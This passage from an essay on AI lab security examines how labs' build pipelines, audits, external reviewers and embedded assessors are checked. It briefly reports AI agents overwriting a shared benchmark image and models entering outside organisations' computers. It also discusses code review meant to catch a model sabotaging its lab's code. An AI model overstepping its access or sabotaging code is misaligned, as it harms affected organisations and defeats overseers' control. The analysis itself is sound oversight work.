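A better reason to bring security and evaluation together is that the scores in a system card are only as reliable as the harness, questions and machines that produced them. When OpenAI's agents replaced a benchmark image in a shared cache, they created both a security problem and an evaluation problem. Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model as more dangerous if it can insert flaws into code that survive expert review. That tests the model's skill at sabotage, but not whether the lab's own review and build process would catch it. A lab could address this in one paragraph of its system card by giving the commit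 of the harness, the people who could change it and the result of an independent re-run.

### The evidence that someone does look

#### Frameworks that cover internal development

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on weight security, pull request reviews, and isolated environments for training and evaluations. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that year also covered pull request monitoring. These subjects, which are close to the build system, appear because Anthropic worries that one of its own models might sabotage its code. A reviewer looking for malicious changes by a model could also catch those made by a person.

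The coverage follows the threat, however, and reviewing pull requests would have missed both the Lightning and the TanStack attacks.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's external assessment of the part of this material that includes those controls. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report, so METR could judge whether the argument was coherent but not whether the controls were running.

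#### Security audits

OpenAI's audits are the best evidence that outsiders examine its systems. A SOC 2 Type II audit tests whether the controls a company describes worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company manages its security systematically, and the standard's catalogue of controls includes secure development, change management, and separation of development, test and production systems.

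An outsider can't tell from either certificate whether the auditor looked at a signing workflow. The company defines the scope of the audit, and under ISO 27001 it may leave out controls if it justifies the omission. SOC 2 reports normally go to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a business that buys from OpenAI, unlike the general public, can ask for one and check whether its system description includes the CI/CD system.

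Auditors also work from samples. If a lab has 2,000 workflows, five of them dangerous, and an auditor examines 25 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the five is about 6%. Several honest audits could easily have missed OpenAI's misconfigured signing workflow. A scanner can read every workflow, but the best one in the comparison described earlier still missed more than a quarter of the weaknesses. An assessor should therefore ask whether the lab examined each of its release workflows individually, since there are probably few enough for a person to read.

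#### Reviewers and embedded assessors

Anthropic's policy provides for two outside checks. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, and Anthropic states that this review does not cover substantive outcomes. External reviewers also examine the Risk Reports. The company must commission a full review only when a report covers a model that crosses the policy's automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits important information, though Anthropic's oversight trust can request one at other times.

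The policy requires these reviewers to be experts in evaluating dangerous capabilities and tendencies in models, but none of them has to know how to attack a build system. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, and it should give the security sections to a specialist.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's and that it could require narrow redactions but not veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

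Embedded assessment is the most promising of the checks because an assessor inside the company can see settings and logs that a reader of reports can't. How much it adds on build security depends on the agreed scope. The organisations that do these assessments specialise in how models behave and work internally, so their staff may never open a workflow file. Even so, an embedded assessor could quickly run a useful check by picking a recent release and asking staff to trace it back through its approval, runner and source commit.

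Outside evaluators also bring their own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July incidents, in which its models entered real organisations' computers, to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. Any outside tester who receives an unreleased model or a powerful account needs the same isolation and credential controls as the lab.

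### Promised, audited and publicly evidenced controls

A statement such as "we secure our software supply chain" could mean several things, and an assessor should record which one the evidence supports.

**A promised control** is one that the company says it has or will have. Almost everything in the table is a promised control, including Anthropic's 2024 plans and OpenAI's offline training. Anthropic's roadmap has dates, and the company reports when it changes them. In May 2026 it moved a deadline for its security research from May 15 to September 30 and explained why. In October it reported that it had broadly met the goal but had not built the matching physical security. That record gives some reason to trust the remaining goals. The roadmap's 2027 goal of "a strong majority" of improvements is harder to judge, because a company can reach a majority while leaving out the hardest items.

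An **audited control** is one that an independent person has tested, with a defined scope and date. OpenAI's certificates count for the controls within their scope. METR's August review doesn't count as an audit of Anthropic's isolation or code review, because the reviewers worked from the company's description.

A **publicly evidenced control** is one that outsiders can check, and there are more of these than the frameworks suggest. Anyone can check whether a lab's npm or PyPI packages carry provenance, whether its public repositories run an outsider's job without approval, and whether its workflows pin outside actions to a commit. Signing certificates are visible to every user, so outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had replaced its own. These checks cover only what a lab publishes, but a lab that is careless there is unlikely to be careful with its internal systems.

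Incidents are also public evidence, usually that a control was missing on a particular day. On March 31, 2026, OpenAI's signing workflow installed a package that was a few hours old, and Anthropic published source code without checking for it. Both companies had already made general commitments to protect their software or intellectual property.

Frameworks rarely specify how much of the company a control covers, and OpenAI's unfinished rollout in May illustrates the problem. OpenAI could have truthfully said it had adopted a minimum release age without revealing how much of the company still lacked one. Assessors should ask what percentage of the company each control covers and which exceptions can reach signing keys or weights.

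VentureBeat suggests a question for every AI supplier: does the company attack its own release pipeline as a test, including its runners, identity tokens, install scripts and publishing checks, and when did it last do so, with what scope? It treats the absence of a date and a scope document as a finding in itself, which is sensible. Three more questions would make the answer harder to dress up:

- How many workflows can publish or sign something under the company's name, and how many of them did the test cover?
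- Did the testers start with an ordinary employee's access, an outside contributor's, or both?
- Which findings are still open, and who has agreed to leave them open?

A lab may reasonably withhold the answers, since a list of open weaknesses would help an attacker. It can instead give them to an embedded assessor or to a large customer under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the test's date and scope and the name of the tester.
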